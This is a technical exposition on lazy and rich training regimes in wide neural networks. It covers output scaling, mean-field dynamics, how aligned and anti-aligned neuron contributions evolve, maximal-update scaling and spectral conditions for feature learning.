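Mei and colleagues compared this equation with the training of 800 neurons. The task was to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions that had the same centre but different spreads. Because the task is the same in every direction, only the length of each neuron's weight vector mattered. Histograms of these lengths during training closely matched the numerical solution of the equation.

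Dmitry and Lauren, in *Mean field sequence*, tested the idea of a common background more directly. They trained a wide network with two-dimensional inputs, whose neurons formed a cloverleaf pattern when plotted by their weights. They held this network fixed as the background and trained 2,048 new neurons, each responding only to the background. Together, the new neurons formed the same pattern and gave a similar loss. The match failed when the background came from a network closer to the lazy kind.

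The loss is a convex function of ρ, so any mixture of two distributions has a loss no greater than the corresponding average of their losses. Convexity alone does not guarantee that training finds the best distribution, because neurons cannot jump to distant weights, even when a jump would lower the loss. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove that if the distribution of neurons converges, it converges to a global minimum, under two main conditions. The neurons must start out sufficiently spread over the possible directions, and their contributions must scale in a regular way with their weights, as ReLU contributions do. The theorem gives no estimate of the width or training time needed.

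Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, derive the corresponding law for the output. It has the same form as the law for the linearised network, except that the kernel depends on the current population of neurons, so it changes as they move. At a fixed time, the output of a network with N neurons differs from the infinite-width prediction by about 1/√N. Under certain conditions, this difference shrinks to about 1/N late in training. These derivations are formal calculations, not complete proofs.

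*Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) connects the population description with lazy training by including the output scale α in the equation. When time is scaled so that the output learns at an order-one rate, the neurons move at a speed of about 1/α. With α = 1, the features and the output change at the same pace. With a large α, the output can reach its target while the neurons have hardly moved, and the kernel stays close to its initial value. If a substantial error remains after a time of order α, the neurons may have moved an order-one distance. Boix-Adserà and Littwin's guarantee also stops applying at this time. Lazy training is thus the early part of training, and training may end before the features have had time to change.

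The 2018 analysis by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen required the number of neurons to be much larger than the number of weights per neuron. The 2019 paper removes this requirement, but training steps must still be smaller when inputs have more dimensions. Its bound on the error falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of neurons, but grows exponentially or faster with training time, so it is of little use for very long runs.

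### Changing the output scale without the learning rate

Networks with different values of α can be compared fairly only if they have reached a similar loss, because changing α at a fixed learning rate also changes how much each step affects the error. In the network of 10,000 neurons with α = 100 and a learning rate of 1, if the average of φ_i² is 1 and only the readout weights are trained, one step removes the whole error. If α rises to 1,000 at the same learning rate, a step changes the output by 100 times as much and multiplies the error by −99. If α falls to 1, a step removes only a ten-thousandth of the error. After 100 such steps, the readout weights have moved by about one per cent, which looks like lazy training, but the network has also removed only about one per cent of its error.

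Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, mapped these failures in several kinds of image network. They varied the output multiplier over ten orders of magnitude and searched for a workable learning rate at each value. Their parameter γ corresponds to 1/α here. For small γ, the lazy end, the best learning rate was proportional to γ², matching the factor 1/α². At much lower rates, the networks learned nothing in the available steps, and much higher rates made the loss explode. In a narrow band just above the stable range, the squared loss rose sharply and then fell.

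The rule N/α² does not hold when α is far below 1. In that range, the highest usable learning rate was proportional to γ^(2/L), where L is the number of layers of weights. In a network with one hidden layer, L is 2 and the rate becomes N/α. The rate must be lower than N/α² because the weights have to grow during training. With α = 0.01, the product of a typical readout weight and activation must reach about 100 before the output can reach 1, so each grows to about 10. The tangent kernel then grows about a hundredfold, so a learning rate of N/α² would suit the first step but later be about a hundred times too high.

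### Treating width as the cause of laziness

The relative change, 1/α, does not depend on the network's width, N. With α = 1, widening the network from 10,000 to a million neurons reduces each neuron's starting contribution to 0.000001 and reduces its shift by the same factor, so the features still change by about 100 per cent.

The belief that wide networks must be lazy comes from a convention. Simon and colleagues explain that the early infinite-width theories divided the sum over neurons by √N, which keeps the starting output at a steady size. Later theories divided by N, which makes the starting output vanish but also makes the neurons move further. In the notation used here, the first convention sets α = √N and the second α = 1. Under the first, going from 100 neurons to 10,000 raises α from 10 to 100 and lowers the relative change from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The learning rate N/α²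 equals 1 at both widths, so the change in α is easy to miss when looking at the training settings.

Karkada warns that experimenters can make this mistake even with an adjustable multiplier. If they add a fixed multiplier to a network that follows the √N convention and then vary the width, they also vary the richness of training. Atanasov and colleagues use a parameterization in which width does not affect the amount of feature learning, and they vary γ separately.

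Width helps keep features fixed in a network with random, unpaired neurons. The features stay fixed only if α is large, but α/√N must be no larger than order one, or the starting output will be much larger than the target. Both conditions can hold only when N is large. With 100 neurons, α can be about 10 before the starting output becomes a problem, so the features still change by about 10 per cent. With a million neurons, α can be about 1,000, and the change falls to about 0.1 per cent.

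## Following the parts that agree with the target and those that oppose it

In the 10,000-neuron example with α = 100, each contribution starts at about 0.01 in size. A contribution is aligned if it agrees with the target function and anti-aligned if it opposes it. With random weights, about 5,000 contributions are aligned and add up to roughly +50, while about 5,000 are anti-aligned and add up to roughly −50, so the output is close to zero. Training then shifts every contribution by 0.0001 toward the target. The aligned total rises to 50.5 and the anti-aligned total rises to −49.5, so the output changes by 1, and half of that change comes from neurons that still oppose the target.

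### Fixed features and the overlap-squared rule

Let y(x) be the target. The overlap o_i between neuron i's feature φ_i(x) and the target is the average of φ_i(x) y(x) over the training inputs. Neuron i is aligned if its readout weight a_i has the same sign as o_i.

Suppose that the features are fixed and the output starts at exactly zero, so the remaining error is the target itself. One step of gradient descent at the learning rate N/α² changes the readout weight by

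Δa_i = o_i/α,

and the contribution by (α/N) Δa_i φ_i = o_i φ_i/N. The overlap of this change with the target is

o_i²/N,

which is never negative. The readout weight does not appear in the result, so an anti-aligned neuron helps as much as an aligned one whose feature has the same overlap. Take two neurons with an overlap of 0.5 and readout weights of 1 and −1, in the network with α = 100. Both readout weights rise by 0.005, to 1.005 and −0.995. The first neuron now supports the target slightly more, and the second opposes it slightly less.

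A neuron switches from opposing the target to agreeing with it only if its readout weight was smaller in magnitude than the shift. If the readout weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and every overlap is 1 or −1, the shift is 0.01, and about 40 of the 10,000 neurons switch. Each adds 0.0001 to the learned change, as every other neuron does, so together they account for only 0.4 per cent of it. Nearly all of the opposing neurons' share comes from those that still oppose the target, but less strongly.

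Because the overlap is squared, a feature with an overlap of 0.1 supplies a hundredth as much as one with an overlap of 1. The blog post *infinite width mlps as an ensemble prior* applies this to a toy network with two types of feature. "Perfect" features equal the correct label, +1 or −1, on every training example, and random features are +1 or −1 by coin toss. With n training examples, a random feature's squared overlap is 1/n on average, so it takes n random features to supply as much as one perfect feature. If there are 100 examples and one feature in a hundred is perfect, each type supplies about half of the learned function. The random features match the labels only by luck, which is one reason fixed features can need a lot of data.

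Each feature also contains patterns that have nothing to do with the target. If the average of y² is 1, we can write φ_i = o_i y + u_i, where u_i has no overlap with the target. The step then changes the output by

y × (average of o_i²) + (average of o_i u_i).

The terms in the first average are squares, so they add up without cancelling. In the second average, some terms are usually positive and others negative at any given input. They mostly cancel, so the average over 10,000 neurons is about a hundredth of a typical term. A feature with no overlap keeps the same readout weight.

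If features that overlap with the target also tend to share some other pattern, the unrelated patterns do not cancel. The network then learns the shared pattern too and must later unlearn it. This happened in the earlier example with two training inputs, whose targets were 3 and 1. The kernel's fast mode raised both outputs together, so the second output rose to about 1.6 before slowly falling back toward 1. A neuron that responds only to the second input has a positive overlap with the target, and training first raises its readout weight. Once the second output has passed 1, training lowers that weight, eventually to below its starting value. Gradient descent never moves a contribution against the remaining error, but it can move one against the target unless the error keeps the target's shape, as it does when the target is a single mode.

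### An exact solution with moving features

When the features also move, an anti-aligned neuron can change its feature, its readout weight or both. In *An analytic theory of shallow networks dynamics for hinge loss classification*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2020) found a case where we can calculate the whole process.

Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and the output scale α. It learns to tell which side of a plane an input lies on. The inputs come from a distribution that is the same in all directions, and the target direction is perpendicular to the plane. They use the linear hinge loss, which falls in a straight line as an example's output moves toward the correct side and is zero once the output passes a margin h, so examples beyond the margin no longer affect training. Like Chizat and colleagues, they subtract the network's starting output.

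For each neuron, let a be its readout weight and w the component of its input weights along the target direction. For this task, w is proportional to the overlap between the neuron's feature and the target, so the neuron is aligned if aw is positive.

Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights according to the average of label times input, taken over the inputs that activate the neuron and have not yet passed the margin. A ReLU neuron is active on half of all inputs, and different neurons are active on different halves. This makes no difference here, because reversing an input also reverses its label and leaves their product unchanged. The average over any half therefore equals the average over the opposite half. By symmetry, its components perpendicular to the target direction cancel. Every neuron thus receives the same signal, of some strength g(t), along the target direction:

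da/dt = g w and dw/dt = g a.

The first equation is the rule for fixed features, in which the readout weight changes in proportion to the overlap. The second says that the overlap itself changes in proportion to the readout weight. Adding and subtracting them gives

d(a + w)/dt = g (a + w) and d(a − w)/dt = −g (a − w).

Let γ be the total signal received so far, which is g added up over time. (It has no connection with the parameter that Atanasov and colleagues call γ.) Then

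(a + w)/√2 grows as e^γ, and (a − w)/√2 shrinks as e^−γ.

The product aw equals half the square of the first quantity minus half the square of the second. At the start, a and w are independent draws from a bell curve of width 1, and so are the two combinations, whose squares therefore average 1. After training for a total signal γ, the average of aw over a very wide layer is

e^(2γ)/2 − e^(−2γ)/2 = sinh 2γ.

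To get from this average to the output, we can write a ReLU as half its input plus half the input's absolute value. The absolute values cancel across the layer, since for every set of weights the opposite set is equally likely. That leaves half of the linear part. Pellegrini and Biroli divide each neuron's input by √d, where d is the number of inputs, so the output is

α sinh(2γ)/(2√d) × (the input's component along the target direction).

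The shape of the output function never changes. Only its amplitude grows, in proportion to sinh 2γ.

### Aligned and anti-aligned parts at three output scales

An example passes the margin when α sinh 2γ is large enough for its distance from the plane. Networks with different output scales therefore pass the margin on the same examples when they reach the same value of α sinh 2γ. The table describes these networks when this value is 1. The aligned part is e^(2γ)/2 and the anti-aligned part is e^(−2γ)/2.

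| Output scale α | sinh 2γ | Aligned part | Anti-aligned part | Aligned neurons | Share of the change from neurons that began anti-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 50.03% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.207 | 0.207 | 75% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.00025 | 99.97% | 18% |

In each row, α times the difference between the two parts is 1. With α = 1,000, this is 500.5 minus 499.5, and both parts are almost as large as they were before training. With α = 0.001, the aligned part is 2,000 times as large as it was before training, and the opposing part is close to zero.

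The two parts are not two groups of neurons, because most neurons contain some of each. A neuron is aligned if its (a + w) is larger in size than its (a − w). Since the first has grown by e^γ and the second has shrunk by the same factor, the neuron is aligned if the starting ratio of (a − w) to (a + w) was less than e^(2γ) in size. For two independent draws from the same bell curve, the probability of this is

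(2/π) arctan(e^(2γ)),

which gives the percentages in the table. In the lazy case, a surplus of 0.06 per cent is enough. Anyone who examined the signs of a few thousand neurons could not distinguish that surplus from chance.

We can also follow one neuron that starts with a = 1 and w = −0.5, so that aw = −0.5. Multiplying out the solution gives

aw = a₀w₀ cosh 2γ + ½ (a₀² + w₀²) sinh 2γ,

where a₀ and w₀ are the starting values. With α = 1,000, the product ends at −0.4994, hardly weaker than before. With α = 1, it shrinks to −0.08. With α = 0.001, it becomes +125, and the former opponent is a strong supporter. Averaging the same formula over all neurons that began anti-aligned gives the last column of the table. Those neurons supply half of the change in the lazy case, and they still supply 18 per cent of it in the rich case, since most of the growth there goes to neurons that had a head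 start.

As γ increases, aw rises at the rate a² + w². The w² term comes from the change in the readout weight and is the overlap-squared rule again, while the a² term comes from the change in the feature. Neither term can be negative, so in this model every contribution moves toward the target throughout training, including those that have not yet crossed zero.

### How the solution compares with trained networks

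Pellegrini and Biroli tested the solution on networks of 400 neurons with 100 inputs. With α = 1 and 100,000 training examples, they plotted the weights of ten neurons over 2,000 steps. The weights closely followed the formulas until late in training. The network then correctly classified all the training examples and about 99 per cent of new ones.

This run went further into the rich regime than the middle row of the table. With 100 inputs and a margin of 1, an example at distance 1 from the plane passes the margin only when α sinh 2γ reaches 20. According to the solution, more than 98 per cent of neurons are aligned by then if α = 1.

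They also trained networks on 10,000 examples at two extreme output scales. With α = 1,000, the weights moved a short way along nearly straight lines. With α = 0.001, the paths curved, the weights became large, and all neurons ended close to the line a = w. The network with α = 1,000 misclassified about 4 per cent of new examples, and the one with α = 0.001 about 2 per cent. These were single runs with very different learning rates, so they are weak evidence that rich training improves accuracy.

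When written in terms of γ, the equations for a and w do not contain α. Neurons with the same starting weights therefore follow the same path at every output scale, and α determines how far they move along it. If there were unlimited examples, some would always lie too close to the plane to have passed the margin, so γ would keep growing, roughly as the logarithm of time, and even a network with a very large α would eventually leave the lazy regime. With a finite training set, training stops once every example is past the margin, and for large α this happens while the features are still nearly fixed.

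In a more realistic test, Pellegrini and Biroli trained 400 neurons to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They took the difference between the average odd image and the average even image as the target direction. During the first 30 steps, when the training loss fell by 65 per cent, the weights moved much as in the exact solution. Pellegrini and Biroli expected this agreement to hold only early in training, while the network learns the coarse difference between the classes.

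### When an opposing part changes sign

Because a + w grows by the same factor by which a − w shrinks, their product a² − w² stays constant. An anti-aligned neuron can therefore become aligned only if its smaller-magnitude weight changes sign. In the example with a = 1 and w = −0.5, w passes through zero and the feature reverses, while the readout weight a stays positive. With a = 0.5 and w = −1, the readout weight would change sign instead. If a = −w exactly, both weights shrink toward zero together and neither crosses it.

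Two studies of larger networks have counted sign changes among individual weights. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) trained a language model from random weights and compared each weight's sign with its starting sign. The share of changed signs rose early in training but typically stayed well below one half, the share expected if the final signs were unrelated to the initial ones. Across models with 30 million to more than 10 billion weights, sign changes were rarer in larger models. Sakai and Ichikawa argue that signs rarely change because a weight must pass close to zero to change sign, and few weights do so more than once.

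In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found much more change in an image network. They used three methods that leave a network with only 10 per cent of its weights and draw on information from the full network during training. About half of the signs changed, mostly in the first ten passes through the data. The new signs also affected accuracy. For one of the methods, a sparse network that started with the learned signs matched the original accuracy of about 75 per cent, but one that started with the learned magnitudes and random signs reached only about 71 per cent.

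Neither count shows how many contributions changed from opposing the target to supporting it. Suppose a neuron has 100 input weights of size around 1, and the target direction depends on all inputs equally. Changing each weight by 0.1 can move w from −0.5 to +0.5, which reverses the sign of the feature's overlap with the target, but only about 4 of the 100 weights change sign. The overlap could therefore change sign for most neurons even if nearly all weights in the network keep their signs. Counting these changes requires calculating each contribution's overlap with the target before and after training.

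### The same algebra and sparse solutions

In the solution above, one signal drives all the neurons. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a model in which every input has its own. Its output is Σ β_j x_j, an ordinary linear function of the inputs, but each coefficient is a difference of squares:

β_j = u_j² − v_j².

With u = (a + w)/2 and v = (a − w)/2, this difference is aw, so the model has the same algebra as Pellegrini and Biroli's neurons. When the correct coefficient is positive, u_j² is the aligned part and v_j² is the anti-aligned part, and the roles reverse when it is negative.

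All the u_j and v_j start at the same size s, which makes every coefficient zero. (Woodworth and colleagues write α for this starting size.) Gradient descent in very small steps multiplies u_j by e^(γ_j) and v_j by e^(−γ_j), where γ_j is the total overlap so far between input j and the remaining error, times a constant. Therefore

β_j = 2s² sinh 2γ_j.

To see the effect of s, suppose there is one training example, with inputs 2 and 1 and a target of 2. Any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fit it exactly. The first input is twice the second, so γ₁ is always twice γ₂. Solving for the end of training gives the following coefficients.

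| Starting size s | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

When s is large, the γ_j stay small, and sinh 2γ_j is nearly proportional to γ_j. Each coefficient then grows in proportion to its input's overlap with the error, as with fixed features. The result is close to 0.8 and 0.4, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. When s is small, the γ_j must become large, and each coefficient grows exponentially. The first input's growth factor is then the square of the second's, so β₁ reaches nearly 1 while β₂ is still tiny. As s approaches zero, the result approaches 1 and 0, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. Such fits tend to be sparse, with most coefficients equal to zero.

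Woodworth and colleagues prove that the two limits hold for any number of inputs and examples if training reaches an exact fit. Between the limits, training minimises a penalty that changes gradually from the sum of squares to the sum of absolute values. This requires both squares. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) points out that gradient descent on the coefficients, without a second layer, leads to the smallest sum of squares instead.

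The starting values need not all be equal. If some inputs start with larger u_j and v_j than others, lazy training (large s) gives them larger coefficients, because a given signal changes those coefficients more. In this model, these initial differences stop affecting the result in the rich limit, as s becomes small.

When inputs are nearly equally useful, s may have to be extremely small to get close to the sparse solution. If the inputs in the example were 1.1 and 1 and the target 1.1, the sparse solution would again be 1 and 0, but starting at s = 0.01 would give about 0.71 and 0.32. For the second coefficient to be 1 per cent of the first, s would have to be about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that for some problems s has to shrink exponentially to get close to the sparse limit, whereas a moderately large s is enough for the other limit. With cubes or higher powers in place of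 squares, which correspond to deeper networks, s doesn't have to be nearly as small to get close to the sparse limit.

If the true coefficients are sparse, starting with small u_j and v_j lets the model find them from far fewer examples than it has inputs. Training is also slower, because the starting point is close to the point where every u_j and v_j is zero and all the gradients vanish. According to *Mind the Drift* (2026), steps of ordinary length also change the result by making the model behave as if it had started from a different size, which depends on the path taken during training.

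The squares in this model can't become negative, so a part that opposes the target can only shrink. Woodworth and colleagues also consider the simpler version β_j = u_j v_j and show that if u_j and v_j start with equal size, neither can change sign, which is the case a = −w again. The u² − v² model avoids this problem because each input has one part of each sign from the start, much as a wide random layer contains neurons of both kinds.

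### Deciding whether two items are the same

Both models above have targets that a linear function could represent or separate. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied a target that depends on a relation between two input items. Each item is a list of d random numbers, and the network has to give a positive output if the items are identical and a negative one if they differ. The tests use items that did not occur in training.

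A neuron's weights consist of two halves, v₁ for the first item and v₂ for the second. Suppose φ squares its input. The average activation is |v₁ + v₂|²/d if the two items are the same and (|v₁|² + |v₂|²)/d if they are independent. The difference is 2 v₁·v₂/d, so the feature's overlap with the target is positive if the two halves point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones.

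When the readout weight a is fixed at 1 or −1 and training increases the average margin (the output times the correct sign), the gradient changes v₁ in proportion to a v₂ and v₂ in proportion to a v₁. These equations have the same form as those for a and w, with the two halves v₁ and v₂ in their place. If a is 1, the sum v₁ + v₂ grows and the difference v₁ − v₂ shrinks, so the halves become parallel. If a is −1, the difference grows and the halves become antiparallel, pointing in opposite directions. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the weights with the largest average margin have exactly this form for squared activations, fixed readout weights and unlimited training data.

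Here, "antiparallel" means that the two halves of a neuron's weights point in opposite directions, not that the neuron is anti-aligned with the target. A neuron with antiparallel halves is active when the items differ, and its negative readout weight then lowers the output as the target requires, so its contribution is aligned.

A network that they built by hand shows how the two kinds of neuron work together. It has four ReLU neurons. If S and S′ are the sums of the numbers in the two items, its output is

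|S + S′| − ρ |S − S′|,

where ρ is the strength of the negative readout weights. For identical items the second term vanishes and the output is positive. For different items, the answer is correct if |S + S′| is smaller than ρ |S − S′|, which has a probability of (2/π) arctan ρ. This is the formula for the share of aligned neurons, and it appears for the same reason, as both compare the sizes of two independent draws from a bell curve. With ρ = 1 the network is right about different pairs half the time, and with ρ = 10 about 94 per cent of the time. The negative readout weights therefore have to be larger than the positive ones.

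ReLU networks that Tong and Pehlevan trained in the rich regime developed this pattern, including the larger negative readout weights. In the lazy regime, the hidden weights stayed close to their random starting values, and the readout weights correlated only weakly with how parallel the halves were. The fixed-feature rule would produce this result, since it makes each readout weight slightly more positive or negative according to its feature's overlap. The rich networks also generalised from far fewer training items.

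The support for the ReLU case is weaker than the theorem for squared activations. Tong and Pehlevan estimated accuracy with a heuristic argument that treats the neurons as independent random processes, but its predictions agreed well with their simulations. They also found similar patterns in networks that compared images of random dots or of shapes made from five squares. With photographs, where "same" meant the same class of object, the richest network did worst, perhaps because it overfitted, and a slightly less rich one did best.

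### What the solvable models leave out

Simon and colleagues caution that each solvable model of nonlinear learning describes only part of the process and that no general theory connects these models. The part that Pellegrini and Biroli's model describes depends on symmetry. All neurons receive the same signal because the data look the same from every direction and the target has a single direction.

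With less symmetrical data, ReLU neurons that are active on different inputs receive different signals. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) gives an example with 50 neurons and two-dimensional inputs. Early in training, while the weights were still small, some neurons turned toward the positive examples and others toward the negative ones. The rest died, meaning they ended up inactive on every training example. A dead neuron adds nothing to the output on those examples, and its gradient there is zero, so further training on them cannot reactivate it. An opposing neuron can therefore stop contributing to the output without ever becoming aligned.

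The exact solution also assumes so many neurons that chance differences among them average out. In a layer that wide, some neurons start with the right signs and can learn the target even if others cannot. Gadhikar and colleagues cite a proof that when a network has only one ReLU neuron, that neuron can fail to correct an unfavourable starting sign.

More neurons do not help if the shared signal is wrong. With a finite training set, the average of label times input points slightly away from the target direction, and Pellegrini and Biroli show that every neuron then turns toward the same slightly wrong direction. These errors add up across neurons instead of cancelling. They also grow relative to the useful signal during training, because the signal falls in proportion to the fraction of examples that have not passed the margin, while the error falls only as the square root of that fraction.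 In the simulation with α = 1, the two became equally large after about 50 steps, roughly when the errors on training and new examples began to diverge. Mislabelled examples weaken the useful signal and make this happen sooner.

The models above start both layers at similar sizes or hold one layer fixed. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a model with a single linear neuron in which the two starting sizes can differ. Those sizes determine which layer changes more, and a version of the conserved quantity a² − w² explains why. Suppose aw has to rise from 0 to 1. If the readout weight a starts at 10 and the feature weight w starts at 0, w has to move to about 0.1 and a hardly changes, so the network learns by changing its feature. If a starts at 0 and w at 10, a moves to about 0.1 and the feature stays almost fixed. The network learns the same function in both cases.

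In ReLU networks, this difference can decide whether training is rich. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues trained wide networks to match a narrow one, starting from the same small overall scale. The neurons gathered around the narrow network's directions when the readout weights started out larger than the hidden weights, but not when the hidden weights were larger. How far the features move therefore depends on the starting size and learning rate of each layer as well as on the output scale.

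## Small weight changes inside a deep network

In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden neuron adds up one term for each number in the input, so its weights and its activation change by similar amounts. A neuron in the second hidden layer adds up one term for each of the N neurons in the layer below, so its activation can change by an order-one amount even when each of its weights changes by a negligible amount. In a deep network, we therefore have to work out the changes in weights and features separately.

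### One step of training in a hidden layer

Take two neighbouring hidden layers of N neurons each. Let z_j be the activation of neuron j in the lower layer, and W_ij the weight from that neuron to neuron i in the upper layer. The upper neuron computes

h_i = Σ_j W_ij z_j,

and its activation is φ(h_i). The activations are of order one, and the weights usually start at random values of size about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for N = 10,000. The 10,000 terms have random signs, so h_i starts at about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

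Let δ_i be the backward signal at neuron i, meaning the rate at which the loss falls as h_i rises. Raising W_ij by a small amount raises h_i by z_j times that amount, so gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight by

ΔW_ij = η δ_i z_j.

The table of all these changes is an outer product: each entry is one number from the list of backward signals times one number from the list of incoming activations. When the layer receives the same activations again, the weight changes alter h_i by

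Δh_i = Σ_j ΔW_ij z_j = η δ_i Σ_j z_j².

As in the readout layer, each incoming activation appears twice, once in the weight change and once as the input which that change multiplies. The weight changes are therefore correlated with the input, and every term in the sum has the sign of δ_i. If each weight changes by 0.0001, h_i changes by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which is as large as its starting value, although the initial weights are a hundred times larger than the changes.

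### The same layer at two output scales

The size of the backward signal depends on how strongly the upper layer affects the output. Suppose the output is (α/N) Σ a_i φ(h_i) and the remaining error is 1. Then δ_i is about α/N in size. With a learning rate of 1/α², each hidden weight changes by about 1/(αN) and h_i changes by about 1/α. (The earlier learning rate was N/α²; it becomes 1/α² here because the weights start at 1/√N instead of 1.)

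The relative change in the features is thus 1/α, as with one hidden layer, but the weight changes are N times smaller than the feature changes. Maximal-update scaling sets α = 1, which lets the features change as much as they can without the changes growing with width. Tangent-kernel scaling, used in the early infinite-width theories, sets α = √N. The table gives typical sizes for N = 10,000.

| | Maximal-update scaling (α = 1) | Tangent-kernel scaling (α = 100) |
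|---|---|---|
| Backward signal δ_i | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Hidden weight at the start | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Change in hidden weight | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| h_i at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Change in h_i | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in output due to one hidden weight | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Change in output due to all 100 million | 1 | 1 |

Under maximal-update scaling, the weights move by one per cent of their starting size and the features by about 100 per cent.

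The last two rows are the same in both columns because α cancels. To first order, the change in one hidden weight changes the output by a_i² φ′(h_i)² z_j²/N². This is never negative, so the contributions add without cancelling, both over the weights entering each neuron and over the neurons.

### Why only one choice remains

The designer of a deep network can choose a starting weight size and a learning rate for every layer. Karkada shows that only one of these choices is free if training is to work well at large width. The derivation uses a linear network with two hidden layers, trained for one step on one example.

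It starts by splitting the change in a layer's values h into three terms, since both the weights and the incoming activations change:

Δh = ΔW z + W Δz + ΔW Δz.

In the first term, the layer contribution ΔW z, the weight changes act on the old activations. In the second, the passthrough contribution W Δz, the old weights pass on changes from the layer below. The third, ΔW Δz, is the interaction between the two changes. With N = 10,000 and α = 1, the layer contribution is a coherent sum of about 1. The passthrough contribution is also about 1, because it adds 10,000 terms of size 0.01 that behave much like a random sum. The interaction is only about 0.01 if the changes in the incoming activations are unrelated to their old values. Near the start of training, Karkada measured layer and passthrough contributions of similar size and a negligible interaction, though the interaction may matter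 later.

Training then has to meet three criteria:

- **Nontriviality:** a step changes the output by an amount that does not depend on width.
- **Useful updates:** the change in each layer's activations, multiplied by the backward signal and summed over neurons, lowers the loss by an order-one amount.
- **Maximality:** each layer's own weight changes supply a non-negligible share of the change in its activations, so that no layer is effectively frozen.

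Nine quantities must be determined: a starting size and a multiplier that acts like a learning rate for each of the three weight matrices, and the size of the change in each of the three layers of activations. Nontriviality gives one constraint, useful updates give three, and maximality gives two, because the first layer satisfies maximality automatically. Starting both hidden layers at order one gives two more. These eight constraints leave one free quantity, the size of the change in the hidden activations.

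The useful-update criterion requires the product of δ_i and Δh_i to be about 1/N for each neuron if N neurons are to lower the loss by an order-one amount together. This choice therefore involves a trade-off, because features can move further only if the output is less sensitive to them. In the table, the product is 0.0001 in both columns (0.0001 × 1 in one and 0.01 × 0.01 in the other).

In this notation, the free quantity is the output scale, which can lie anywhere between 1 and √N. Above √N, the initial output grows with width. Below 1, the weight changes would magnify the backward signal at the next step and make training unstable. When Karkada trained a convolutional network outside this range, it either diverged or learned very slowly, and the problem got worse with width.

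*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), by Yang and Hu, considers all scalings in which the starting sizes, multipliers and learning rates are powers of the width. It proves that if such a scaling is stable and changes the output, its infinite-width limit either learns features or behaves as a fixed kernel, but never both. For example, setting α to the fourth root of the width N gives a feature change of 10 per cent at N = 10,000 but only 1 per cent at N = 100 million, so the limit is a fixed kernel. At any finite width, training can fall anywhere on a continuous range between the two behaviours.

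### Measuring how far a matrix has moved

Whether the hidden weights "barely moved" depends on the measure used. The usual one is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the 10,000-by-10,000 matrix above, the Frobenius norm is 100 for the initial weights and 1 for the change under maximal-update scaling, so the relative change is one per cent. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. It is about 2 for the initial weights and 1 for the change, so the relative change is about half.

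The two norms give different results because the random initial matrix acts on all directions to a similar degree, whereas the one-example update acts only on the input's direction. Since the layer receives that input, the spectral norm is a better measure of the update's effect on the activations.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, turn this into a rule for any layer. The spectral norms of the weight matrix and of its update should both be of order

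√(number of outputs / number of inputs).

The spectral condition for feature learning requires each layer's weight matrix and its updates to have a spectral norm of order √(outputs/inputs). This is order one for a square hidden matrix and 0.01 for a readout layer with 10,000 inputs and one output. The individual readout weights are then about 0.0001, as in maximal-update scaling. At large width and after a fixed number of steps, maximal-update scaling is provably the only stable scaling that meets the condition in every layer. Tangent-kernel scaling violates it because its initial readout weights are too large and its hidden updates are too small.

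Networks of width 16 to 4,096 were also trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 images. Under maximal-update scaling, the relative change in the second hidden layer's features and the spectral norm of the relative weight change both stayed roughly constant as the width grew, while the Frobenius norm of the same weight change shrank. Under tangent-kernel scaling, the feature change and the spectral norm both fell as one over the square root of the width. Each network trained for 10,000 steps, more than its width, so the predictions held for longer than the theory guarantees.

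Lee and colleagues found that the relative Frobenius change of weight matrices between hidden layers fell in proportion to one over the width. Tangent-kernel scaling predicts this rate, while maximal-update scaling predicts one over the square root of the width. Using the rate to distinguish the two requires training networks of several widths, because a change of one per cent in a single network could come from a rich network of width 10,000, whose features changed by about 100 per cent, or from a lazy network of width 100, whose features changed by about 10 per cent.

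### The same sum under Adam

Most large language models are trained with a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Every weight then moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. In the simplest version, W_ij moves by η in the direction of the sign of δ_i z_j, and h_i changes by η Σ_j |z_j| in the direction of δ_i. The contributions to h_i also all have the same sign here, so they add up. If the activations are +1 or −1 and N = 10,000, a learning rate of 0.0001 changes h_i by 1.

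With a million neurons and the same learning rate, h_i would change by 100. The learning rate of hidden layers therefore has to fall as 1/N, as Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) explain in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. A language model's embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. It does not sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay the same. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the infinite-width classification to Adam and similar optimisers.

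### Whether updates stay correlated with their inputs

The outer product guarantees a coherent sum only for the input that produced the update. A real update averages over many inputs, and the layer then receives new inputs, from earlier layers that have also changed. Researchers have therefore measured how much correlation remains, which they usually call alignment. (The word here refers to weights and inputs, and says nothing about whether a contribution agrees with the target.)

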